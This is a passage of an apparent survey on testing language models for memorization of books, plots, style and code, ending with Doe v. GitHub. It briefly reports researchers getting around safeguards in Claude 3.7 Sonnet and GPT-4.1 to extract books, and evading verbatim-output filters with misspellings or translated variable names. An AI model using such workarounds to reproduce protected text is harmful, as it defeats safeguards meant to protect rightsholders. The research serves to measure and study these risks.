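Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue, without providing any more of the text. They first had to get around safeguards in two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

A commercial model's output can repeat itself, skip a page or switch to new text, so it needs a different score. Ahmed and colleagues find the runs of words that appear in the same order in both the output and the book. They join runs separated by only a few words, discard joined passages with fewer than 100 matching words, and report what remains as a share of the book. Text that appears out of order may not count, so the score can be too low.

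| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

These figures do not rank the models by memorization, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported the most successful run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% largely reflects the refusal. They also tried restarting at each chapter to test whether the model had memorized more.

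They also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, which favours high scores. Even so, they recovered 10% or less of the book in most experiments. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet they recovered at least 94% of each of four books: this one, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Extraction failed on all four models for Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War* and for the control, a novel published in July 2025.

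A small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero on the same book, yet its output retold events from the opening with the right character names. The score is correct for wording but cannot detect reused events or names.

### The dispute over five-word matches

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that three commercial-scale models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower task. The fine-tuning data did not include any of the 81 test books. The longest verbatim passages exceeded 460 words.

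The percentages come from a measure called *bmc@5*. Liu and colleagues divide a book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o summarizes each one in about half as many words. The fine-tuned model then writes 100 versions of each excerpt from its summary. Liu and colleagues find every run of five or more words in these versions that also appears anywhere in the book. They then remove any stretch of five or more words that the run shares with the prompt, so that text copied from the prompt doesn't count. The score is the share of the book's words that at least one remaining match covers.

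Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid. Cooper helped develop the book tests described above and makes three main objections:

- **Five words are too few.** A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could easily be a coincidence, especially in outputs that add up to 100 times the length of the book. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 had coverage of 20–51% although no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.
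- **The summary may give away the wording.** Suppose a summary of Jones's fable says that "the water rises a little higher each time and at last reaches the brim". A model could turn this into "the water rose a little higher until at last it touched the brim". The first ten words match Jones, and no five of them appear together in the summary, so all ten would count as memorized.
- **The controls do not test for these errors.** Liu and colleagues should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. They did fine-tune models on computer-generated stories instead of real books, and their conference abstract describes the result as "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

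Cooper also criticizes the claim that such outputs could replace the books. The matches are scattered and out of order, and nobody could assemble them without a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

None of this applies to the longest passages, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction because a model could not reassemble hundreds of consecutive words from a summary.

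A fuller version of Liu and colleagues' paper contains evidence on each objection. It breaks down coverage by the longest match that contains each word:

| Test | Coverage from matches of 5 or more words | Share of the book in matches of 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| Average when fine-tuning used a different author's books | 48.5% | About 2.7% |
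| Average when fine-tuning used the same author's books | 35.2% | About 0.6% |

The last column for the two averages is an estimate, the average coverage multiplied by the share of covered words in long matches. Long matches alone cover most of *Coraline*, which is strong evidence that GPT-4o had memorized much of it. But in an average book nearly all the coverage comes from shorter matches, so bmc@5 is weak evidence of how much of that book the model had memorized.

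To estimate chance matches, Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with outputs that the models had written for unrelated books. The average score was 11.1%, well below the averages in the table, which is evidence against pure coincidence. The comparison does not address leakage, though, because a summary of an unrelated book contains the wrong names and events.

They tested separately for leakage by checking whether summaries that shared more with their excerpts led to longer matches. Over 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero. However, they used only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper's objection is mainly about short matches.

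Two other results count against leakage as a full explanation. First, GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% on the same summaries before fine-tuning, with no match longer than 26 words. Cooper would reply that fine-tuning on novels may simply make a model better at turning summaries into novelistic prose. The second result is harder to explain without memorization. After fine-tuning, 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the excerpt in the summary.

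Cooper seems right about the headline measure, and Liu and colleagues seem right that the models had memorized long stretches of some of these books. Running the same procedure on novels published after the models were trained would show how much of the remaining coverage is false. The chance comparison with unrelated books cannot replace that test.

### Training that skips some tokens

Developers can reduce exact recall by changing the *loss*, the penalty a model receives during training for predicting tokens badly. The loss normally covers every token. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced the *Goldfish loss*, which leaves some tokens out. The model still uses those tokens as context, but it isn't trained to predict them at that point in the passage. A fixed rule skips the same tokens each time an identical passage appears, so repeating the passage doesn't train the model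 to predict them. When the model is later generating the passage, it has to predict each skipped token without that training, and a wrong prediction can lead it away from the original.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with and without this method on texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The Goldfish models skipped 2% of tokens. Each model received 50 tokens and had to write the next 500. Rouge-L scores measure how many words the output shares with the original in the same order, with 1 for a perfect copy. After seeing the texts 128 times, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most of them. The Goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as the ordinary ones on other tasks.

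Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, used a variant of the method for Apertus, two open models from Swiss institutions with 8 and 70 billion weights. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens and report that the method prevented verbatim recall even of texts that were repeated 128 times in training. This is good evidence that a large model can be trained without learning to recall texts exactly. They also removed material from the training data if its owners had opted out, so a low score on a copyrighted novel might only mean that the model was never trained on it. The Gutenberg comparison is better evidence for the loss itself, since both kinds of model were trained on the same texts.

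A model that no longer recites a passage may still have memorized most of it. Suppose it gives 49 tokens of a 50-token suffix a probability of 95% each, and the remaining token 1%. The whole suffix then has a probability of 0.95⁴⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.08%. This is just below the 0.1% cut-off but far higher than the probability of unseen prose. An evaluator could check for such partial memorization by supplying the low-probability token and seeing whether the model continues correctly, or by comparing the probabilities with those of control passages.

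Famous texts may also be harder to protect, because they circulate in slightly different versions. If the gaps fall in different places in each version, the model could learn every token from one copy or another. Low overlap in wording doesn't show whether the model can paraphrase a text, retell its plot or state its facts, so *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* measures retained knowledge separately.

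## Testing for copying of content, plot and style without the wording

A model can pass every test for exact wording and still reproduce a text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, showed this with a filter that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens on a list of frequent training text, the model must choose another, so it can never copy a listed run. When the filter was applied to GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data, the outputs became less similar to the training passages, but some were still close copies. A misspelling, a changed space or an "&" in place of "and" broke the exact match, and the model then continued the passage.

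GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code, and it stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game Quake. When Ippolito and colleagues translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names. Even without a filter, counting near copies as well as exact ones raised measured memorization by up to a factor of two. They chose their cut-off for a near copy by reading examples, and they warn that it may count too many passages or too few.

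These outputs still share most of their wording with the original. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai et al., 2024) applied the same kind of filter to models writing stories. With Llama 3 70B, the filter reduced near-exact copying of novels from 10.5% of prompts to 0.6%. The share of stories that repeated many events from a novel was 6.9% without the filter and 7.2% with it, and the share that reused several characters stayed at about 15.5%. The model also answered questions about the books equally well with the filter. This is expected, because a plot can be told without any particular run of ten tokens.

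Evaluators therefore need measures that do not depend on wording. Each of the five main ones has its own weakness.

| Measure | What it detects | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two paraphrases | Memory of one wording over another with the same meaning | Misses content that the model learned without the wording |
| Questions about facts or events | Content, in any wording | Credits good guesses and knowledge from other texts |
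| Overlap in characters and plot events | Reuse of a story | Counts events that are common in the genre, and misses renamed characters |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness in meaning | Rates independent texts on the same subject as similar |
| A language model as judge | Any feature that the instructions describe, including style | Unreliable in borderline cases |

An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The embedding of the sentence about the crow's stones would be close to that of Jones's version of the fable, but also close to that of every other version. Chen and colleagues tried a measure of this kind on copied passages, but it agreed so closely with word overlap that they reported only word overlap. For whole stories, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) cites an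 embedding-based tool, AIStorySimilarity, whose scores correlate at 0.72 to 0.85 with human ratings of plot and character. This correlation shows that the tool detects similar stories, but a high score doesn't establish that one story came from the other.

### Memory of one paraphrase over another

The best-controlled evidence comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of otherwise identical models, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, paraphrases, biographies and test questions inserted. They randomly chose how many times to insert each item, from 0 to 256, and used the items with zero copies as controls. They also removed web documents that already contained any of the items. The models had 1 or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, of which the inserted text made up at most 0.08%.

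For the paraphrase test, the researchers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then checked which version the trained model gave a higher probability. For a model that had seen neither, this would be the inserted version about half the time, however natural or awkward the two sentences were. Over 1,000 pairs, that share would fall between about 47% and 53% in 95% of experiments. The trained models began to give the inserted version a higher probability more often than chance with as few as four copies.

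This is strong evidence, but only about wording. Both sentences mean the same thing, so a model that had learned only the meaning would score 50%. The test is useful because it can detect wording that the model has memorized too weakly to recite. Similarly, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens gave measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data than to unseen ones, but tests of exact recitation showed a difference only for passages that appeared at least 16 times.

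An evaluator of a finished model cannot plant sentences in its training data, but could paraphrase a published sentence and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. The original may get a higher probability only because it reads better than a paraphrase written for a test. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with sentences published after the model was trained, and use the rate at which those originals get the higher probability as the baseline.

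Paraphrases in a model's output are harder to find than exact copies. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models the beginnings of texts from the models' fine-tuning data, then used plagiarism-detection software to search the rest of those texts for passages that resembled the output. The software sorted matches into verbatim copies, paraphrases and "ideas", where one text condenses the other. For a model fine-tuned to summarize news, it flagged 20.7% of cases, and only 1.3% were verbatim, so a test for exact copies would have missed nearly all of them.

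But some of these matches would occur anyway. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned a model themselves, on another collection of news articles, and ran the software before and after:

| Type of match | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 3.58% | 4.23% |
| Idea | 0.66% | 0.65% |
| Paraphrase, higher confidence | 4.28% | 6.23% |
| Paraphrase, lower confidence | 5.46% | 11.22% |
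| Total | 13.98% | 22.33% |

The software flagged 14% of cases before the model was trained on this collection, although earlier training data may have included some of the articles. More than two-thirds of the increase came from paraphrases to which the software assigned low confidence.

Even the increase may not all be memorization, because fine-tuning also taught the model to summarize. News articles often repeat information, so a summary of the first half can match the second half even if the model has never seen the second half. Fine-tuning for sentiment classification, which does not require summaries, raised the rate on film reviews only from 0.78% to 0.80%. Zeng and colleagues attribute such differences between tasks to how much detail each task requires the model to retain. Testing the summarizer on articles left out of its fine-tuning would show how much of the increase depends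 on having seen the text.

### Learning a fact without its sentence

Questions can test for content directly. *FictionalQA* used GPT-4o to invent 100 events, outline each one, and turn the outlines into news stories, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. The researchers trained models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the events. Models trained on the outlines soon predicted them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. Models trained on the varied documents improved more, well before the strongest of them had memorized the wording. However, there were fewer outlines than documents, so the models saw each outline more often, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of varied wording from that of less repetition.

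Wei and colleagues found a related pattern with biographies of invented people. They trained a second set of models on many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies. When the prompt supplied every other detail about a person, the larger model trained on rewordings picked the missing detail from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on rewordings did better, at least for people who appeared many times. That model had apparently linked the facts to the person, not just to the neighbouring words.

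The result does not hold for every kind of content. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did no better than chance on the original questions. The smaller model could not generate the biographical facts either. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that content which survives rewording in one test will survive it in another.

### Characters and plots

Chen and colleagues tested whether models copy plots and characters from 118 copyrighted novels that have CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 listed about 20 important events from each guide's summary. The model under test received the beginning of a story based on one of these events and had to write an original story. A smaller language model then checked which of the listed events occurred in that story. A story counted as copying the plot if it contained more than five of the events, and as copying characters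 if it named more than three of the novel's characters whom the prompt had not mentioned.

A separate test measured near-exact copying by giving models 200 words from one of 16 novels and comparing their output with the novel's next 50 words. The table also shows how fluent the stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Near-exact text | Plot events | Characters | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
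| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.7 |

A model that copies less wording can still copy more plot. GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters. Chat training reduced every kind of copying in Llama 3 70B. In Mixtral, it cut near-exact copying from 1.0% to 0.1%, while event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. These models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still useful.

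When people checked the event detector's output, only 68% of the events it reported were in the story. The name test did better, with 93% of its reports correct, but it relies on exact matches. A model could avoid detection by renaming the characters it copies, and a story about people called Jack, Mary and Tom might match a novel by chance.

A plot match also does not identify the text that the model learned from. A model could have learned the plot of a famous novel from reviews, film adaptations or study guides without training on the novel. This may not matter for copyright, because the plot is the novelist's either way, but it does matter for a claim that the model memorized the novel.

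### How often unseen novels would match

Two detective novels may both have a body in the library, a false confession and a gathering of suspects, even if neither author has read the other. The rates in the table include any such matches. To know how much of a rate is due to memorization, an evaluator also needs the rate for comparable novels that the model has never seen. Chen and colleagues' main results do not include this rate.

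Coincidence probably explains little of Llama 3 70B's average, judging by indirect evidence from the weaker models. If stories often shared more than five events with a novel by coincidence, every competent writer would produce such matches. Llama 2 13B Chat wrote more fluent stories than Llama 3 70B, but only about 4 of its 1,770 stories (0.2%) passed that threshold, compared with about 122 for Llama 3 70B. However, a more capable model might still be better at guessing what happens next, and an average over 118 novels is weak evidence about a single formulaic one.

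Controls for plot would take more work than controls for wording, but the steps are clear:

1. Choose novels in the same genre that came out after the model's training. Leave out sequels and retellings of older books, for the same reason that Cooper and colleagues removed quotations from their control books.
2. Write new summaries of the old and new novels by the same method. Study guides exist mainly for famous books, and they may describe plots in more detail than a reviewer would.
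3. Extract the same number of events from each summary, and use the same prompts, number of attempts and event detector for every novel.
4. Rank the novel under test among the unseen ones and calculate its p-value.

The same procedure shows which plot events are ordinary. If a model often includes a false confession when prompted with the openings of crime novels it has not seen, then reproducing the false confession from the novel under test is weak evidence of copying. This is filtration based on measured frequencies, whereas a judge has to rely on a general sense of what is stock material.

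A check that takes less work is to score each story against the events of a different novel in the same genre. This would identify matches caused by events common in the genre and many of those caused by the detector's mistakes. It would miss matches that follow naturally from the prompt, since the prompt comes from the novel being tested. If a story begins with a will that disinherits the eldest son, a quarrel over money is likely whether or not the model has memorized the book.

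Without such a baseline, an evaluator can report that a model's stories resemble a particular novel, but not how much of the resemblance comes from memorization. A very specific match, such as the name "Sandman Slim" in the output mentioned earlier, can still be convincing evidence of memorization by itself, because genre conventions wouldn't suggest it.

### Using a language model to judge style

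Style is harder to break into a list than plot. Scharrenberg and Sun's system, PSALM, uses a language model to compare two texts with ten evaluators based on EU copyright law. Six score similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the design of the fictional world. Three check for parody, pastiche and quotation, which the law sometimes permits. The last estimates how much the texts rely on stock elements.

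Each evaluator breaks its subject into parts. For plot, the judge (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) compares the chain of events, the overall structure, the conflicts, the turning points, the handling of time and the way the threads come together. It then combines these into one of five scores between 0 and 1, giving generic plot functions the least weight. Scharrenberg and Sun based the weights on their own reading of the law and literary theory and did not calibrate them against court decisions. The system scores stock elements separately instead of removing them before the comparison, so a high plot score can still come partly from them.

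Scharrenberg and Sun tested the evaluators on 50 pairs of texts they had designed to represent clear levels of similarity, and scored each pair five times. More than four-fifths of the scores were within 0.1 of the intended value, and the largest errors came from the evaluators for character and pastiche. They say that PSALM is more reliable at detecting very high or very low similarity than at deciding borderline cases. They also acknowledge that matching the intended scores on their own examples does not show that the evaluators would match the judgment of a lawyer or a court, and borderline cases are the most likely to reach a court.

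They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 500 passages from Dutch literature written before 1900, in modern Dutch or English translation. On one group of passages, the English model's average score for style and voice rose from 0.18 to 1.00, but its average for exact matches and word overlap also rose, from 0.05 to 1.00. The model was reciting the passages, and a recited passage has the same style as the original, so these scores are not evidence that the model had memorized style separately from wording.

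In the next stage, which is a better test, Scharrenberg and Sun used *unlearning*, further training meant to suppress particular texts, on that group of passages. Exact matches disappeared and word-overlap scores fell to about 0.15–0.20, while scores for writing style and narrative voice fell to about 0.25–0.35. They conclude that some of the style remained.

That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The remaining style scores are not far above the original 0.18, and the original model was prompted with abstract themes, whereas the later ones received the questions from their fine-tuning, which mention characters, settings and events. Scharrenberg and Sun cite statistical tests to show that the unlearned models had not returned to the original level, but the results table compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones. Language models had also translated all the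 passages, so some of the style attributed to the author may come from the translation.

A control for style would address most of these problems. The evaluator would give every model the same prompts and score each output's similarity to passages by the target author and by other authors of the same period, translated in the same way. An output would count as evidence that the model had learned the target author's style only if it were more similar to that author's passages than to the others.

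### Whether copying and learning can be separated

One objection is that copying and learning are the same thing at these levels. Anyone who reads enough novels learns that missing heirs tend to return, and it makes little sense to ask which novel they learned it from. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that memorization becomes harder to distinguish from knowledge once a definition goes beyond exact wording.

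The objection holds for missing heirs, but not for content that general knowledge could not supply. The biographies in *Hubble* contained randomly chosen email addresses. For people whose biographies appeared most often, the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address from 15 similar ones 86% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time, so the model must have learned the addresses from the planted text. Nationality is weaker evidence, because even models that never saw the biographies could often guess it from the name.

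Invented content is not always enough, as *FictionalQA* shows. Its researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the invented events and kept the rest back:

| Questions about | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events kept back | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by 13.4 percentage points on events described in its training text and by 12.9 points on events that were not. With about 2,000 questions in the first group and 1,000 in the second, the half-point difference could easily be due to chance. Training on ordinary web text alone produced no such improvement, so the fiction caused it. But nearly all of the gain came from something the invented events had in common, perhaps patterns in GPT-4o's writing or wrong answers that were easy to rule out.

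Planted controls can also fail. One test set in *Hubble* had groups of questions that shared an opening sentence. Some questions from a group went into the training data while others served as controls. The model trained on the planted text got more than half of these controls right, whereas models trained without it got almost none. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded this test set when measuring the effect of repetition.

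Researchers can distinguish copying from learning by planting content in the training data, if they choose at random what the model sees. The same idea could work for plots. A researcher could write stories with 40 turning points, each with two possible outcomes, such as whether the gardener or the sister finds a lost letter. A coin toss would decide which outcome goes into the training text. After training, the researcher would ask the model to retell the stories in new words and count how many outcomes match the training text. A model that had learned only how such stories usually go would match 20 of the 40 on average, and 30 or more only about 0.1% of the time, even if one outcome were always the more natural choice.

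This requires control over the training data, so it can show that a type of model memorizes plots, but not that a particular commercial model memorized a particular novel. To show the latter, an evaluator still has to rely on unseen novels and on details too unusual for the genre to explain.

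## Testing code, from identical lines to shared design

To compare the plots of two novels, a reader first has to decide what the plot events are. A computer can do much of the equivalent work on a program because programming languages have exact grammars. It can remove comments, ignore names, trace which calculations depend on which, and run the program to see what it does. This makes code the easiest kind of text to test one level at a time, although a person or a model still has to describe the overall design.

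### Four types of clone

Software engineers call similar pieces of code *clones* and sort them into four types. The Python function below adds up a list of prices.

```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result += price
    return result
```

| Type | How a second version might differ | Nearest level in *Gates Rubber* | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical | Only in spacing and comments | Source code | Text or token matching |
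| 2. Renamed | `prices` becomes `costs` | Source code | Token matching that ignores names |
| 3. Edited | A new line skips negative prices | Source code, or the algorithm if little of the text survives | Syntax trees and data flow |
| 4. Same function, written differently | The body is just `return sum(prices)` | The algorithm, or only the module's purpose | Running both versions on the same inputs |

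The two schemes correspond only loosely. Two functions that do the same job in different ways might share an algorithm that took effort to design, or only their purpose, and a court would treat those cases differently. Clone types also describe fragments of code and do not cover how a whole program is divided into modules, which Computer Associates accused Altai of copying.

JPlag, a plagiarism detector that universities use on students' programs, turns each program into a sequence of grammatical tokens such as "loop begins" or "assignment", dropping names and formatting. It then looks for long runs of tokens that two programs share. MOSS, from Stanford, computes a number from every short run of code and keeps some of them as the program's fingerprint. Comparing fingerprints is fast enough for large collections. Both tools catch copies with renamed variables, but someone can defeat them by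 inserting or reordering statements every few lines, so that no shared run is long enough to count.

A *syntax tree* records how the parts of a program nest inside each other. A tool that compares trees can still match a loop after someone adds a line to it. *Data-flow analysis* records which values each calculation uses. The result of the function above depends on a starting value of zero and on every price, even if a programmer replaces the `for` loop with a `while` loop.

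Running the programs compares only their behaviour. All correct solutions pass the same tests, so passing them is hardly evidence of copying. A shared wrong answer to an odd input is much better evidence, like the shared errors in *Gates Rubber*. Tests also cannot prove that two programs agree on every input, and no general method can.

### What to filter out of code

Code is so repetitive that an evaluator who skips the filter will find memorization nearly everywhere. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, give the example of a prompt that ends in `range(10`. Any competent model will close the parenthesis, whether or not it has seen that program before. An evaluator looking for memorization of a particular program would normally remove:

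- boilerplate, such as the lines that load libraries or read a command's options
- calls to an interface, since a program that uses a library has to use the library's names
- standard idioms, such as the usual loop for reading a file line by line
- licence headers, which appear word for word at the top of a great many files
- code for tasks with only one sensible solution.

As with prose, what to filter out depends on the question being studied. A memorized licence header is almost no evidence that a model memorized the program beneath it, so a test for memorized programs can filter headers out. But the programmers who sued GitHub over Copilot complained that the tool omitted such notices, and a study of that complaint would need to keep them.

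The last item on the list is the hardest to recognize by reading the code. The *Altai* judges asked whether efficiency left a programmer only one or two choices, and they relied on experts to answer. An evaluator can measure this by giving the same task to programmers who have never seen the original. If 12 out of 20 write the same loop as the original, the loop is ordinary. If none of them does, the loop is unusual, but 20 solutions are too few to show how unusual. A feature that 14% of programmers would choose still has about a 5% chance of appearing in none of the 20 solutions (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 100 solutions, a feature that about 3% of programmers would choose has the same chance of being missed.

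Models can produce 100 solutions more cheaply than people can, but they may have trained on the original. If five models reproduce a peculiar feature because they all memorized it, the feature will look ordinary and the filter will discard the best evidence. The solvers should therefore be models whose training data ended before the original appeared. Even these models are not independent if they learned from the same public code, so a few human solutions are a useful check.

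### Studies of memorization in code models

The first studies adapted methods from research on prose. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes two common designs, one of which is to let a model write from an empty prompt and then search its training data for matches. Yang and colleagues used this design in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023). They sorted the matches into 14 categories and reported that code that occurred more often in the training data also appeared more often in the output.

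The other design applies the prefix-and-suffix test to training files. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, tested ten models. Larger models memorized more, and code models memorized less than models trained on prose. The second result may reflect the amount of repetition in each training collection rather than a property of code, because it compares different models trained on different collections. Both studies predate the models that programmers now use.

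*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) also began with an extraction attack. The models had memorized licences, probably because so many projects include them, as well as documentation, data structures and unique pieces of code. The unique pieces matter most here because a filter would remove the licences.

Pappu and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish memorized code from code a model could guess. They used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, and 6,554 Python programs that a larger Google model had written for the experiment. They discarded targets that were shorter than ten tokens or closely resembled their prompts. They counted an example as memorized if Nano-1's output was within a 10% edit distance of the target but the output of a control model, which had not trained on these programs, was not. This version of counterfactual memorization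 takes less compute because it uses one control model for all the examples.

They also planted information that no model could guess. In 1,489 of the programs, they replaced a file name with a path chosen at random from 100 invented ones, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`. A model that had learned the list of paths, but not which path went with which program, would pick the right one about 1% of the time.

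The purpose was to compare ways of training on programmers' preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a separate *reward model* learns to score code the way people would, and the code model then trains to get higher scores. The code model never receives the reward model's examples in full. *Identity preference optimization* (IPO) skips the reward model and trains the code model on the preferences directly.

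| How the examples reached the code model | Lines of code memorized | Planted paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through a reward model, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The first two rows are a fair comparison, and the difference is large. A single score per output carries little information about the examples behind it, so there is little for the code model to memorize. Pappu and colleagues also conclude that IPO carries a higher risk than RLHF, but the evidence for this is weaker. They tested IPO on different models, and its rate was also close to zero for the planted paths, which most resemble private data.

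Later training removed only part of what a model had memorized. Of 319 lines memorized during fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorized after reinforcement learning on other data. The paper's abstract says that memorized examples survive "in the majority of cases", but these figures are just under half. For the planted paths, the result depended on how strongly the training penalized departures from the earlier model. The model reproduced 54.8% of them before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it reproduced the same share with the strongest penalty but only 12.6% with the weakest.

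*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) tested whether asking ChatGPT for original code prevents copying. ChatGPT wrote Java programs with and without such a request, and the programs were compared with existing code using JPlag. The request made no significant difference, and the paper concludes that users cannot ask ChatGPT to avoid reusing code. But the similarity scores were close to zero in both conditions, so there was almost no similarity to reduce. A fairer test would use prompts known to produce copies.

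Other researchers look for the origin of code after a model has written it. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that finds the likely origin and licence of generated code, and cites LiCoEval, a benchmark of how well models comply with licences. Such tools can supply a candidate source to test against controls.

### One function at four levels

The numbers in this example are invented. A function in a model's training data converts text such as "1h30m" into a number of seconds. The evaluator gives the model the function's name and a one-line description, then compares the model's version with the original at four levels. The evaluator repeats the test on 99 controls, functions of similar length and purpose published after the model's training ended.

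At each level, the p-value is one plus the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate, divided by 100.

| Level | Controls scoring at least as high | p | Below 0.0125? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Text with names ignored | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Control flow (the arrangement of loops and branches) | 12 | 0.13 | No |
| Algorithm | 70 | 0.71 | No |

To keep the overall chance of a false positive to 5% across the four tests, each p-value has to fall below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. By this threshold, the tests support the claim that the model memorized the function for identical text and renamed text, but not for control flow or algorithm.

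The failed tests show that a match in control flow is weak evidence of memorization here, because the model's output matches the control flow of 12 of the 99 unseen functions just as well. They do not show that the model memorized the function's text without its control flow, since the text includes the loops and branches. If the model had produced a function with the same loops but entirely different text, the evaluator could not have shown that it had memorized the original.

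The number of controls limits what the test can detect. With 79 or fewer, the p-value is always at least 1/80, which is not below 0.0125, so even a perfect copy would not reach significance. With 99, a single matching control would raise p to 0.02, which is too high to support the claim at that level.

### *Doe v. GitHub* and identical copies

The programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI had published code under licences that typically let others reuse it if they keep the author's name and copyright notice. They allege that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code without either. Their main claim relies on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing *copyright management information*, such as an author's name or the terms of a licence.

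In 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, ruled that this section covers only identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). Read strictly, his rule might let a defendant escape liability by renaming one variable. Tigar then allowed an immediate appeal on this "identicality" requirement (Sinatra, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, 2024). The publishers' association STM and other rightsholders filed a brief arguing that the requirement conflicts with the statute's wording and purpose.

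In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in a September 16 opinion by Judge Eric Miller. The court reasoned that, on the programmers' own account, Copilot writes a new work that never had a notice rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. This makes the degree of similarity less important, and the claim failed even though the complaint included examples described as "essentially verbatim".

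CCIA, an industry association that filed a brief supporting the defendants, acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The court declined to consider another theory about the input to the models because the programmers had forfeited it. Two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal and survive in the trial court.

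An exact copy of a long, unusual function is strong evidence that Copilot memorized it, but under this ruling it does not establish that anyone removed a notice. The ruling also does not decide whether the same output would infringe the programmers' copyright in the code itself, because the claim concerned missing notices.

### The chardet rewrite

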